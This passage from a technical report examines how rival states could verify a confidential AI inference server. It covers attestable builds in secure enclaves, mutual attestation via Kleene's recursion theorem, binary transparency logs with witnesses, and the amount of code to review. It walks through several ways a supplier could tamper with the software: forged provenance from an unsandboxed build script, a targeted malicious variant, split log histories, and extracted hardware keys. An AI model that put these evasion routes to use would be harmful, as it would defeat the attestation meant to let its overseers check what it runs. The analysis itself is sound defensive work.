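Two of the three, THOR and SPRINT, also protect data with cryptography instead of a TEE, so they have no attested measurement to reproduce. THOR computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, at about 0.2 tokens per second. The server could not read a state's records, whatever software it ran, but it could still return a false verdict. Two states would therefore need some other proof that it had run the agreed AI verifier.

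#### OpenPcc itself

OpenPcc does not meet the paper's own test, because its prototype starts from an ordinary Debian image and contains NVIDIA's closed software. The table seems to grade OpenPcc on its intended design, as the paper mentions in passing, but it grades the other systems only on public evidence. OpenPcc also gets full marks for user anonymity, although the prototype still reveals users' IP addresses to its gateway.

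#### Meta

Among the large services, Meta's Private Processing, which summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, is the most similar to the server described in this report. It runs on SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In the October 2026 version of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises to release the service's binaries to "eligible researchers", who can then "reproduce their role" in a setting close to the real one, which means running the binaries rather than compiling them. Meta keeps the model weights and system prompts private.

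The security firm Trail of Bits audited the service before its launch and listed the lack of a reproducible image as a separate finding. According to Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), Meta replied that it had automated its builds with checks on where each binary came from, and was "working towards greater build reproducibility". Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) credits Meta with progress but says that full reproducibility "remains challenging". NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed the service, argued that outsiders could check it completely only if Meta published the source code for every component and attestation covered them all.

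Even with a reproducible image, outsiders would have trouble keeping up. Meta releases a new base image every week and lets old ones expire within weeks. If a release contains a security fix that is still secret, Meta can withhold the files from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. Researchers could therefore receive an image after Meta has stopped using it.

Meta also records the hash of a "runtime kernel cache" for its language model. The hash apparently pins the GPU kernels that the server would otherwise compile at each start, but it does not show what source code they were compiled from.

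Trail of Bits found another weakness that no rebuild would have exposed. The confidential VM read environment variables after the hardware had taken its measurement. Someone at Meta could have used one to load a malicious library, and every customer would still have seen the expected measurement. Meta has since restricted what the variables can contain.

The obstacles differ by provider. Apple and Google control most of the software that runs on their own chips, and could choose to publish much more of it. Even if Meta published all of its own code, outsiders could not rebuild the whole system, because some of the code belongs to NVIDIA. Apple accepted the same limit when it moved part of its service to NVIDIA GPUs.

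## Building inside secure hardware instead of rebuilding

In an attestable build, the supplier compiles the program once inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the hash of the output. The relying party only has to check the signature and compare a few hashes, whereas verifying a reproducible build requires a second compilation.

### What enters the TEE and what the hardware signs

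Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, set out a design and tested it on AWS Nitro Enclaves. A build goes through these steps:

1. The build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image, which contains the compilers and a small supervising program called the Enclave Client.
2. The Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave.
3. A program in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash. The Enclave Client accepts only one such hash per build.
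4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the hash of the finished binary.
5. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash together.
6. The service publishes the signed statement and destroys the enclave.

The sandbox is necessary because a build script can run any command. The TEE protects the enclave from the machine's operator but not from programs inside it, and the hardware measures the enclave's software only at the start. Suppose a supplier submits the inference engine with the twenty malicious lines. Without a sandbox, the supplier's build script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of S, the reviewed version, and the hardware would sign the false pair. In this design, the Enclave Client records the true source hash before the script starts, and the sandbox prevents the script from accessing that record.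 The binary's hash can safely come from the untrusted build because the relying party compares it with the hash of the file they received.

The relying party checks the signature as it would for any attestation report. It then checks that the image is the expected one, that the source hash belongs to the reviewed version, and that the last hash matches the binary.

Downloads during the build can weaken the link between the source hash and the binary. *Attestable Builds* lists the method in a comparison table as enforcing builds with no outside inputs, but its text permits internet access as long as the project pins every download. If a script fetches an unpinned file, the binary contains something the source hash does not cover. Two states should therefore cut the network connection once the Enclave Client has the source hash.

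### What the prototype built

The prototype compiled eleven projects without changes to their source code. Five were packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible: GNU Hello, iPXE, GProlog, Scheme48 and NeoVim. The others were the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, TinyCC, libsodium, XZ Utils and the prototype's own checking program.

Starting the enclave took 42 seconds on average, a delay that a build service can hide by keeping a few enclaves ready. The builds themselves took 14% longer in total. With gVisor, a stricter sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, they took 62% longer.

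| Build | Ordinary server | Enclave | Enclave with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPXE | 53 seconds | 49 seconds | 196 seconds |
| NeoVim | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Linux kernel, with GCC | 273 seconds | 279 seconds | 534 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

Hugenroth and colleagues think some small projects compiled faster in the enclave because it keeps all files in memory. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration. By contrast, one organization in Wilde and colleagues' interviews spent five or six weeks making a finished project reproducible.

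The evaluation included no GPU software, but compiling vLLM this way should be possible, since nvcc does not need a GPU. The process ID that nvcc writes into its output would no longer matter, because nobody would compare two builds.

Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. For each of four kinds of attack, Tamarin found a successful attack when the relevant check was missing and none when it was present. The model assumes that the TEE isolates its contents and never signs a false report, and that the public log of build statements can be trusted. Some of the proved statements are also rather weak. One is roughly that if someone has checked that the source matches the recorded hash, then it matches. The proofs confirm that the checks work together under the model's assumptions, but they are not evidence that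 the hardware or the sandbox will resist attack.

### Kettle and its missing sandbox

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source build system from the company Confidential.ai. Kettle runs each build in a new confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, so the signature traces back to the processor's maker rather than to AWS. It also records more than the Nitro prototype, in a provenance document that lists the source version, every dependency, the compilers and the output hashes. The VM can add 64 bytes to its attestation report. The first 32 hold the document's hash, and the rest hold a number chosen by whoever requested the build. Kettle arranges the input hashes in a tree, so a supplier can prove that a particular library went into the build without naming the others.

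Kettle identifies source code by two of Git's SHA-1 hashes, one for the commit and one for the file tree. Git computes the tree's hash from the files' hashes and the commit's hash from the tree's, so if an attacker replaces a file with another that has the same SHA-1 hash, both recorded hashes stay the same. Arko and Asad are therefore mistaken when they argue that recording both reduces the danger of collisions because an attacker would have to make both collide. They also suggest hashing every file with SHA-2 or SHA-3, which would solve the problem.

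The more serious difference is that Kettle has no sandbox yet. Arko and Asad plan to add one, along with limits on what the build can do inside the VM, but they write that the cryptographic chain holds without those limits. That seems too optimistic. Suppose the build script can request attestation reports, as a program with full administrator rights normally can. A supplier could submit malicious source whose build script writes its own provenance document, listing S as the source and the altered binary as the output. The script could then have the processor sign the document's hash without ever having access to the signing key. The report would contain the measurement of a genuine Kettle release, and every check would pass.

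Neither system records everything that happens between the source hash and the output hash. In *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026), the Linux kernel inside a confidential VM logs a hash of each file that the build opens or runs, and a virtual TPM protects the log. When the researchers substituted an unexpected tool, its hash did not match the approved list and the check failed. In tests on four open-source projects of 60 to 1,534 files, compilation still took 80–97% of the time, but the researchers recommend the method for releases rather than everyday development. Two states could also use such a log to see which tools the build used, and so which ones their engineers need to review.

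### When the source stays secret

Rebuilding is impossible for outsiders if the source is secret, but a build inside a TEE can still produce a signed statement about it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, published in October, proposes a statement with three parts:

`d = (H(source), H(build settings), measurement of the output)`

The TEE signs the hash of d. The company publishes d and the signed report, and sends the program directly to the server that will run it. Outsiders never see the source, the settings or the program. When the server later produces its own attestation report, outsiders check that the measurement in that report equals the one in d.

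At this point they know only that the program came from source code with a certain hash. Imamura therefore adds a second TEE, which runs automated audits on the same source code and signs the results together with the same two hashes. The audits can include security scanners, tests with random input, mathematical proofs and reviews by an AI model. If the hashes match, the company has proved that the running program came from source code that produced those audit results.

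Human auditors could use the build statement too. If the firms that reviewed private source code for Google and Meta published the hash of what they had read, an attestable build could link that code to the deployed binaries.

The company still asks others to trust several things:

- **The processor's maker.** Anyone who can forge its signatures can forge the build and audit statements.
- **The building and auditing programs.** Imamura requires that outsiders be able to inspect both. A corrupted compiler inside the builder would defeat the scheme.
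- **The host.** Because cheap physical attacks can extract signing keys, Imamura wants a neutral third party to run the machines and suggests cloud providers.
- **The audits.** A company can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the relying party should decide in advance which audits it requires. A test with random input shows only that nothing failed during that test.

The secret build settings are another weakness. A supplier could leave the source clean and put the twenty malicious lines in a patch that the settings apply before compilation. The auditing program also receives the settings, but it may check only the source. A relying party should insist on seeing the settings, which rarely contain much that a company needs to hide.

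Imamura's prototype covers only part of the auditing. It ran a syntax check and a security scanner on Python scripts inside an SGX enclave.

The company also has to get its source into the TEE without showing it to the machine's operator. With Kettle, the company first obtains an attestation report that covers a new encryption key. It checks that the VM is running an approved Kettle release, and only then sends the source over a connection encrypted with that key.

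### Who builds the builder

The relying party needs a reference value for the builder's own measurement. Otherwise a supplier could run an altered builder that reports any source hash the supplier likes. A second attestable build could be used to verify the builder, but that build's own builder would need verifying too, so the chain has to end with an image that people can check in some other way.

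Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build that starts from as little code as possible. They did not do this for their prototype, whose image is about 1.5 gigabytes and includes all the compilers. Imamura (2026) points out in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* that AWS's standard tool for making such images generally does not give identical results.

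To solve the starting problem, Kettle's developers compile each release with the StageX tools and assemble the VM image reproducibly, so anyone can repeat the process and calculate the builder's expected measurement. The builder can then compile any number of programs that do not build reproducibly.

With building inside secure hardware, only the builder image has to be reproducible byte for byte, but that image may have to be large. Every compiler in it must either be reproducible itself or come with a signed statement from an earlier attestable build. The private-source proposal would also accept a builder that outsiders can inspect only as a binary. They could compute its hash, but they would have to read machine code to check whether it reports source hashes accurately.

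### Two enclaves that each need the other's hash

A related problem arises when two enclaves have to check each other. Suppose a state keeps its training logs in an enclave that may release them only to the approved AI verifier, while the AI verifier may accept logs only from that enclave. Each program therefore needs the other's expected hash. If the hashes are part of the programs, changing one program changes its hash, so the other program has to be updated, which changes the hash that the first program needs.

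The toy hash from earlier, the remainder after division by 97, shows how this goes. Let program A be the number 12bb, where bb is B's hash, and program B the number 34aa, where aa is A's hash. Start with 00 in A:

| Round | Program A | Hash of A | Program B | Hash of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 36 | 3436 | 41 |
| 2 | 1241 | 77 | 3477 | 82 |
| 3 | 1282 | 21 | 3421 | 26 |

Each round adds 41 to A's hash and subtracts 97 if the result is too large. The values never settle, and in this example no consistent pair exists. With SHA-384, a consistent pair might exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find it.

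Imamura's solution is to give each program the other's source code instead of its hash, and let it calculate the hash when it runs. At first this seems no better, because B's source would have to contain A's source, which contains B's. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that such programs nevertheless exist. For any computable task f that takes a program's source as one of its inputs, there is a program e that performs the task on its own source:

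`e(x) = f(e, x)`

A later version of the theorem covers several programs that refer to one another. For A and B, the construction gives each program five parts:

`A = header || name "A" || data || rebuild function || body of A`

`B = header || name "B" || data || rebuild function || body of B`

Both programs contain the same data block, which holds the header, the rebuild function and the two bodies, but not a copy of itself. To reconstruct B, program A takes the pieces out of its data block, writes the name "B", and copies the whole block to where B's data block belongs. This reproduces B's source code byte for byte. Neither program contains a hash, so nothing needs adjusting.

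Most TEEs measure compiled images, so A also has to compile B, and the build has to be reproducible. Imamura tested this with two small Nitro Enclaves. Each took just under 7 seconds to compile the other's image and calculate its expected measurements, compared with less than 0.1 seconds to hash the source alone. The enclaves did not exchange attestation reports in this test.

An inference server would need far more time to rebuild its partner, and its image would have to contain all of the partner's build tools. Imamura suggests an attestable build instead. Program A reconstructs B's source, hashes it, and looks for a signed statement that links this source hash to a measurement. Anyone can deliver the statement, since A rejects it if the hash or the signature is wrong.

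It would probably be simpler for two states with a frozen release to put both programs into one image and choose the role at launch. Each copy could then read the expected measurement from its own attestation report, and the states would have only one measurement to agree on. The image would be larger, and any change to one role would affect both, but a frozen release doesn't change. The recursion method is more useful for parties who want separate images, but it doesn't suit secret code because every program contains the source of all the others. Imamura also describes an older method called MAGE, which stores partly completed hashes instead of source. It works with secret code but needs tools adapted to each type of TEE.

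### What two states would gain and lose

An attestable build removes the need to produce identical bytes, which is the hardest part of a rebuild for much ordinary software. However, both states have to trust the hardware maker for the build.

The two states already trust a hardware maker for the report on the running AI verifier, but a false build statement is worse than a false report from a server. Anyone who extracts a signing key from any accepted processor can sign a statement that the reviewed source S produced an altered binary with hash h′, without touching the machine that did the real build. If both states accept the statement, h′ becomes their reference value, and every later report from the AI verifier will be accurate and will match it. Watching engineers load the agreed binary in a neutral data center would not help, because that binary would be the altered one.

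Hugenroth and colleagues argue that the risk is manageable because the signed report includes the firmware version, so users can reject builds from vulnerable machines and repeat them after an update. For example, the BadRAM attack let an attacker present one image's measurement while running another, and AMD fixed it with new firmware. This check fails if an attacker can also forge the firmware version, as Shen and Qin showed for AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. Users would then have to reject the whole generation of processors.

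TEE.fail showed that newer processors are not safe from someone with physical access. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), that attack and a similar one, Battering RAM, both work because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address identically each time. Fixing this requires new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for as of 2026. The two states could reduce the danger by jointly buying and guarding a few machines and accepting build statements only from those chips. Imamura suggests a cloud provider as a neutral host, but a provider from either country would hardly be neutral.

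If a build is not reproducible, repeating it after a key leaks produces a binary with a different measurement, and the two states have to replace the software they froze. With a reproducible build, they would only need a new signature.

Hugenroth and colleagues also propose combining enclaves with reproducible builds to avoid depending on a single hardware maker. Several enclaves on processors from different makers run the same reproducible build, and the relying party accepts the result if all the hashes agree. A false result would require every maker's hardware to fail in the same way. This would suit two rivals well, especially if each could contribute a processor it trusted, but the builds would again have to produce identical bytes.

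In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) remove the need to trust the hardware maker by running a compiler on a simulated processor that also produces a mathematical proof of what it computed. Anyone can check the proof faster than they could repeat the compilation. The method worked on all 252 C files they tried, 52 of them from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. But the compiler was a teaching project of about 10,000 lines that translated single files into assembly code without linking them into a program, so the method is still far from being able to compile PyTorch. In the private-source paper, Imamura judges that such proofs require too much computation for whole software builds.

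A reproducible build is the better choice for source code that both states can read, because each state can repeat the build on its own machines. Attestable builds could cover the packages that still don't build reproducibly. The fewer of these packages there are, the less the states depend on the hardware maker.

### Could NVIDIA's libraries be built this way?

NVIDIA could keep its source code secret and still produce attestable builds. It could send the source of libcuda and cuBLAS to a public builder over an encrypted connection and ship the resulting files with their signed statements, without making the builds reproducible. The closed-source compiler ptxas runs on ordinary processors, so the builder could presumably compile it first with an open-source compiler and then use it to build the libraries. For GPU firmware, the statement could cover the file before NVIDIA signs it, so NVIDIA's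 signing key would not have to enter the builder.

The two states would then know that the libraries came from source code with particular hashes. This would rule out tampering on NVIDIA's build machines, but NVIDIA could have put the twenty malicious lines into the source code itself, so somebody still has to review it.

If NVIDIA allowed only automated audits, a clean result would be weak evidence that a government able to hire skilled programmers had not hidden a backdoor. Security scanners look for common mistakes, and a good programmer can disguise a backdoor as an unusual one. An AI model might find more, but Imamura notes that such an audit needs a confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's. The model would then depend on the same NVIDIA libraries it was checking. The states could avoid this by running a smaller, slower model on ordinary processors.

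NVIDIA might instead let engineers from both states read the source in a closed room. They could hash the files there and leave without a copy, and the build statement would later link the source they had read to the library on the server. For a single frozen release, they could also compile the library in that room, on a computer that all sides had inspected. They would leave with only the hash of the compiled library, and neither AMD nor Intel would have to vouch for the build.

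## What public logs of released binaries add

A relying party that rebuilds a program or checks a signed build statement learns which source the binary came from. Most users of a service will do neither and depend on reviewers to publish the right hash. A supplier could then show the reviewers one binary and run another for a chosen target.

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2023) describes how the provider of an AI chat service that runs in a TEE could target a single user. The provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, sends that user's requests to a TEE containing a variant of the service that copies them to a third party. The provider signs the variant as a security update. The attestation report is accurate, the signature is valid and the answers look normal. Everyone else gets the unmodified version, so reviewers never see the variant.

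A binary transparency log is a public, append-only record of released binaries or their hashes. If every user's software refuses binaries that are not in the log, the provider has to publish the hash of any variant it ships where reviewers can see it. For this to work, users need to know that an entry is in the log, that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries, and that everyone sees the same list.

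### Checking an entry without reading the whole log

Logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, the same structure of hashes above hashes that dm-verity uses for disks. Suppose a log contains four releases, whose hashes are 12, 58, 33 and 76. The operator joins neighbouring hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. With the toy hash from earlier (the remainder after division by 97), 1258 leaves 94, 3376 leaves 78, and 9478 leaves 69:

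```
              69
           /      \
        94          78
       /  \        /  \
     12    58    33    76
```

The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries. Engineers call this signed summary a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the tree. Suppose a server is running the third release and a client, meaning the user's software, wants to check it:

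1. The client starts from the release's hash, 33.
2. The server sends the hashes that the client needs to get from there to the root, which are 76 and 94.
3. The client joins 33 and 76 and gets 78.
4. The client joins 94 and 78 and gets 69, which matches the signed root.

The client never needs 12 or 58. It would reject an altered release that hashes to 34, because 34 would give 81 and then 72 instead of 69. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other values that lead from 34 to 69.

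Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels below the root, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. With a thousand times as many entries, it needs about 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the client saved a checkpoint when the log had three releases. The right-hand side of the tree held only 33, so the root was the remainder of 9433, which is 24. The operator now sends 94, 33 and 76. The client joins 94 and 33 to get the old root, 24. It then joins 33 and 76 to get 78, and 94 and 78 to get the new root, 69. Both roots match the signed values, so the operator has only added an entry. If the operator had replaced the second release's hash with 60, the value above the first pair would be 96, and joining it with 33 would give 30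 instead of 24.

### Split histories and witnesses

An operator can still keep two trees. Suppose it shows reviewers a fourth entry of 76 but shows one target 80, the hash of a malicious variant. The target's tree has the root 73, and the operator signs both roots. The target's inclusion proof for the variant is valid. The consistency proofs are also valid, because both trees extend the earlier three-entry tree.

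The target and the reviewers can detect the fraud by comparing checkpoints, because they will hold different signed roots for a log of the same length, but most users never compare checkpoints with anyone. The operator also has to keep showing the target the false history indefinitely, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda uses witnesses to prevent this. Witnesses are independent organizations that each store the log's latest checkpoint. When the operator produces a new checkpoint, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the stored checkpoint to the new one, and signs the new one only if the proof is correct. A witness that had signed 69 would refuse to sign 73. Clients ignore any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. A witness stores only one checkpoint per log and doesn't read the entries, so organizations can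 afford to run witnesses for free.

Protection against a split history depends heavily on how many witness signatures clients require. Valsorda's demonstration, a directory of encryption keys, accepts signatures from any two of three witnesses. A Google team runs one, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and Valsorda's firm Geomys runs both the third and the log itself. A dishonest Geomys could show one tree to Google's witness and a different tree to Mullvad's, then sign both with its own witness, giving each tree the two signatures it needs. Valsorda writes that a split history requires a quorum of witnesses to collude with the log's operator, but that claim is too strong for this arrangement because neither Google nor Mullvad would have to collude.

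Suppose there are n witnesses, clients require k signatures, and monitors (the people who read all the entries) require m. The two sets of signers share at least k + m − n witnesses, all of whom must sign both versions of a split history. If clients and monitors each require two of three signatures, the guaranteed overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If monitors required all three, the overlap would be two, and Geomys could not deceive anyone alone. Valsorda makes a similar point about a larger system in which clients require signatures from three of ten witnesses and monitors would need at least eight.

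An operator could also hide the newest entries by showing monitors a genuine but old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version had this gap, and about 15 lines of code closed it by checking the date on the witnesses' signatures.

### What client software must refuse

A log constrains a supplier only if the client refuses to use anything that is not in it. Before sending any data, the client should:

1. verify the attestation report and read the measurement;
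2. obtain the log entry for that measurement, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint;
3. check the signatures of the operator and the witnesses, and recompute the root;
4. stop if anything fails or is missing, without offering the user a way to continue;
5. encrypt the request with the key named in the attestation report.

The server can supply the proof itself, so the client does not have to contact the log.

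Inclusion proofs do not expire, so a malicious host could run last year's release, with a publicly known vulnerability, and still present a valid proof. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest either giving entries an expiry date or having the log issue fresh proofs that no newer entry has replaced the one in use. If the host must fetch a fresh proof every day, users can be at most a day behind the latest release.

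### Four designs

Apple and Tinfoil already use logs in their services. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft built a prototype, the Code Transparency Service (CTS), that also records how each binary was produced. The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes common formats for such records.

| System | What goes into the log | Who can inspect it | Who watches |
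|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all the code in each release | Anyone can read the log and, after a delay, download the binaries | Outside researchers, whom Apple pays for serious flaws |
| Tinfoil, using Sigstore | The expected measurement of each release, signed by the build job | Anyone can read the log and the published source | Tinfoil, and anyone who chooses to rebuild a release |
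| CTS | Signed claims about source, builds, policies and reviews | Anyone can read the log; auditors may also get code that is not public | A small number of auditing organizations |
| SCITT | Any signed claim in the standard format | Whoever the log's operator admits | Whoever can interpret the claim |

#### Apple

An Apple device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. According to a system description in an audit report by Ernst & Young (2026), Apple's tools also compare each new server's measurements with the log before the server receives its certificate from Apple and enters service. Ernst & Young judged Apple's controls over this process effective for the year to April 2026, but did not examine the integrity of the AI service itself.

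Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only the hash of a program that is already handling users' requests. A malicious release could do harm in that time, although Apple could not later deny having logged it.

To attract outside scrutiny, Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Its research tools also check the log's consistency, but that check would not expose a separate history shown to one target. To detect that, researchers need witnesses or checkpoints collected from many devices.

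Apple has published the source of the device program that enforces the logging rule, but Apple also compiles that program and installs it on the user's device. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both operates the service and supplies its hardware root of trust. If an Apple chip falsely reported a logged measurement, the log would not help. For the part of the service that runs in Google's data centers, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data, and it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. If clients rejected reports from chips outside such a ledger, a key extracted from an unlisted machine would be useless.

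Google's Private AI Compute also has a log, and NCC Group assessed its cryptography. *OpenPcc* states that Google does not publish the binaries, so an outsider with a hash from that log would have no file to compare it with.

#### Sigstore and Tinfoil

Sigstore is a public service for signing software and recording the signatures in a log called Rekor. Developers do not have to guard a long-lived signing key, because Sigstore issues a certificate for an identity, such as a particular automated build job on GitHub.

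When Tinfoil tags a new release, a GitHub job builds the image, calculates the measurements the hardware should report, signs them and records them in Sigstore's log. A customer's client fetches the server's attestation report and the signed record, and sends nothing if the measurements differ. Tinfoil runs intermediate servers that pass on these files more quickly, but the client checks everything against AMD's and Sigstore's root certificates, so the intermediate servers can withhold a file but not forge one.

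Customers' requests first reach a router, which runs in its own TEE and checks the servers behind it. The router's code fixes which public repository each model must come from, so Tinfoil cannot switch to another repository without changing the router's measurement. Within a repository, however, the router looks up the latest release and accepts that release's measurement if the Sigstore record is valid, so a new malicious release from the right build job would pass immediately. The SolarWinds break-in showed that a supplier can build and sign such a release without knowing it is malicious.

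Tinfoil describes its image as byte-for-byte reproducible from fixed inputs, so outsiders can check whether a logged measurement matches the published files, though they cannot compile the NVIDIA components from source. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an article from a community of engineers who build such logs, points out that in Sigstore only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature in its name is genuine. If someone took over Tinfoil's build job, Tinfoil would be best placed to notice the extra release, provided it was checking.

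#### The Code Transparency Service and SCITT

CTS records signed claims from everyone who contributes to a service. A chip maker can register its firmware, a developer can register a source release, a build service can register the binary it produced, and a security expert can register a review. CTS returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

CTS checks each claim against a policy before adding it to the log. For a source release, the policy might require that an authorized manager has signed it and that scanning tools have examined it. For a binary, the policy might require that it was built inside a TEE, or that the supplier stored the build files somewhere outside the supplier's control so that auditors can get them later. Complicated checks would enlarge the log's trusted computing base, so CTS can leave them to separate TEEs and verify only the signed results.

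The prototype has about 3,500 lines of C++ and can register 1,550 claims a second. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used it to record attested builds of several projects, including OpenSSL and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (not the Triton compiler). The developers had to change only a few lines of the build files, but the builds needed large confidential VMs and downloaded hundreds of packages.

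CTS runs in SGX enclaves on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. Anyone with the complete log can replay it to check whether CTS followed its policies. Checking that the enclaves run the published code is harder, because Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the framework's SGX measurement only with help from its developers.

SCITT lets different companies' tools exchange such claims. As Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues described it in 2023, a SCITT log reads the standard headers, which name a claim's issuer and purpose, but does not interpret the contents. A receipt therefore shows that a named party made the claim, and someone else has to check whether it is true.

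### Can logging replace source review?

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that users cannot review all the code before they trust a service. Experts still find critical vulnerabilities years after release, and many cloud services change every week, sometimes to fix an urgent security flaw. They propose recording everything and auditing it when someone becomes suspicious. Suppliers would then behave well because they know the evidence will remain.

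The main precedent for public logs of released binaries is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites and had passed 10 billion entries by 2023. Browser makers have stopped trusting certificate issuers that broke the rules. But checking a certificate takes much less work than checking a program. A website owner can look at a list of certificates and see at once which ones they never requested. To check a software release, somebody has to rebuild it and read the code, or read the binary, which AI analysis may make easier.

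Suppose the supplier builds a binary containing the twenty malicious lines from earlier, registers its hash, h′, and claims that the binary came from the reviewed source, S. The log accepts the entry, every customer's inclusion proof is valid, and the conversations leak. If the build is reproducible, anyone who later compiles S can show that the supplier signed a false claim. Someone would still have to read the public source to find malicious lines hidden there.

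Transparency.dev notes that "lies can also be recorded in logs." It compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which may help someone watching to stop a thief at the door but otherwise only help to work out afterward what happened. A log is most useful when its entries are easy to test. The firmware log for USB Armory, a very small computer, records the source version, the build tools and the binary's hash, so anyone can repeat the build. *The Architecture of Accountability*, a 2026 slide presentation, describes a more modest use, in which anyone can check that the list of binaries doesn't change and that no version has two different hashes.

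A public log of released binaries helps against a provider who wants to give one person a special version, because the provider must publish that version's hash to everyone. A log would have recorded the SolarWinds, litellm and xz attacks but not stopped them, since those attackers put their malicious code into releases meant for everyone.

Even honest suppliers log faulty software. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported that a researcher using Apple's public tools had found a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that undermined its privacy guarantees, and had received $150,000. Apple's openness worked as intended, but Apple had already released the software when the researcher found the flaw.

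Deterrence is also weaker between rival states than between a company and its customers. A company caught spying on users may lose its business, but a state that wants one look at its rival's training logs gets what it wants once the leak succeeds, even if it is caught later. The evidence also identifies only a signing key, not a person or a motive. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues list honest mistakes and stolen keys among the reasons for a false claim, and an accused state could blame either.

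A log can help enforce review, because a CTS policy could refuse any release without signed approval from both states' reviewers. The reviewers would provide the protection, and the log would make it hard to skip them or to deny later what they had approved. The argument that software changes too quickly for review is also much weaker for a frozen release, which might change once a year.

### When only two parties need to agree

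Suppose two states have reviewed and built the same frozen release. Each has calculated the expected measurement and set its own client to accept nothing else. Their engineers can compare the 48-byte values in a meeting. A supplier cannot quietly give one state a different version, because that state would see a different measurement. A public log then adds almost nothing, since both states already have the only entry that matters.

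A small shared log would still be useful as a record of the releases, configuration changes and lists of approved chips that the two states might accept over several years. Each state could keep a complete copy and sign every new root, and neither would accept a root without both signatures. As long as one state was honest, nobody could produce a second history with both signatures on it. If the states later disagreed about which version they had accepted in a particular month, either could use the log to prove to a third country which one it was.

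Public logs could also help with components that neither state can read, such as NVIDIA's closed driver. The states would want to use a general release of the driver that is older than the plan for the AI verifier. If NVIDIA logged its releases and independent witnesses signed and dated the log's checkpoints, the states could confirm that a driver file's hash was public by a certain date. They would still need evidence that other customers had received the same file.

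The case for a public log becomes stronger as more countries join an agreement. Allies and smaller members may lack the engineers to rebuild an inference server, so they would have to rely on hashes from states that have them. With a witnessed log, they could at least be sure that they had received the same hashes as everyone else.

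## How much code there is and what reviewing it takes

Rebuilds, signed build statements and logs can tie a running binary to its source code, but somebody still has to read that source. The amount of work depends first on the number of lines, and the published line counts for a GPU inference server vary a lot in quality.

Linux is by far the largest part. The Linux writer sk ran four counting tools on the test release 7.2-rc1 on June 30, 2026 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). One counted every line of every file and found 43.2 million. The other three separate code from comments and blank lines. Two of them found about 32.4 million lines of code, and the third found 30.5 million, mainly because it skips the files that describe circuit boards. All three also count documentation and data tables as code. Counting only the C, assembly and Rust gives about 28.4 million lines.

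*NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025) puts NVIDIA's open modules at about 935,000 lines in release 580.95.05. This figure is only a rough guide, because the same analysis lists one file, nv.c, at 159,862 lines and the whole module that contains it at only 38,762. The larger number is probably the file's size in bytes.

OpenNN's *Source lines of code* reports that PyTorch 2.12.0 has 834,319 lines of C and C++, or 920,576 with the GPU code. OpenNN is a rival library of 37,069 lines, so its developers have an interest in making PyTorch look big. However, they name the counting tool and the folders, so anyone can repeat the count. The count excludes the Python code and the other projects that PyTorch bundles. Factory, a service that automatically generates guides to public code, reports about 570,000 lines of Python.

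vLLM had 785,645 lines of Python on April 30, 2026, according to Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a commercial report for investors. It also had about 32,000 lines of C++. A server does not need the test suite, which accounts for 256,108 lines.

| Component | Version or date | Lines | Limits of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | 28.4 million | C, assembly and Rust only |
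| NVIDIA's open modules | 580.95.05, October 2025 | 0.94 million | Adds up rounded totals for four folders |
| PyTorch | 2.12.0 for the C, C++ and GPU code | 1.49 million | Leaves out bundled projects; the Python figure is approximate |
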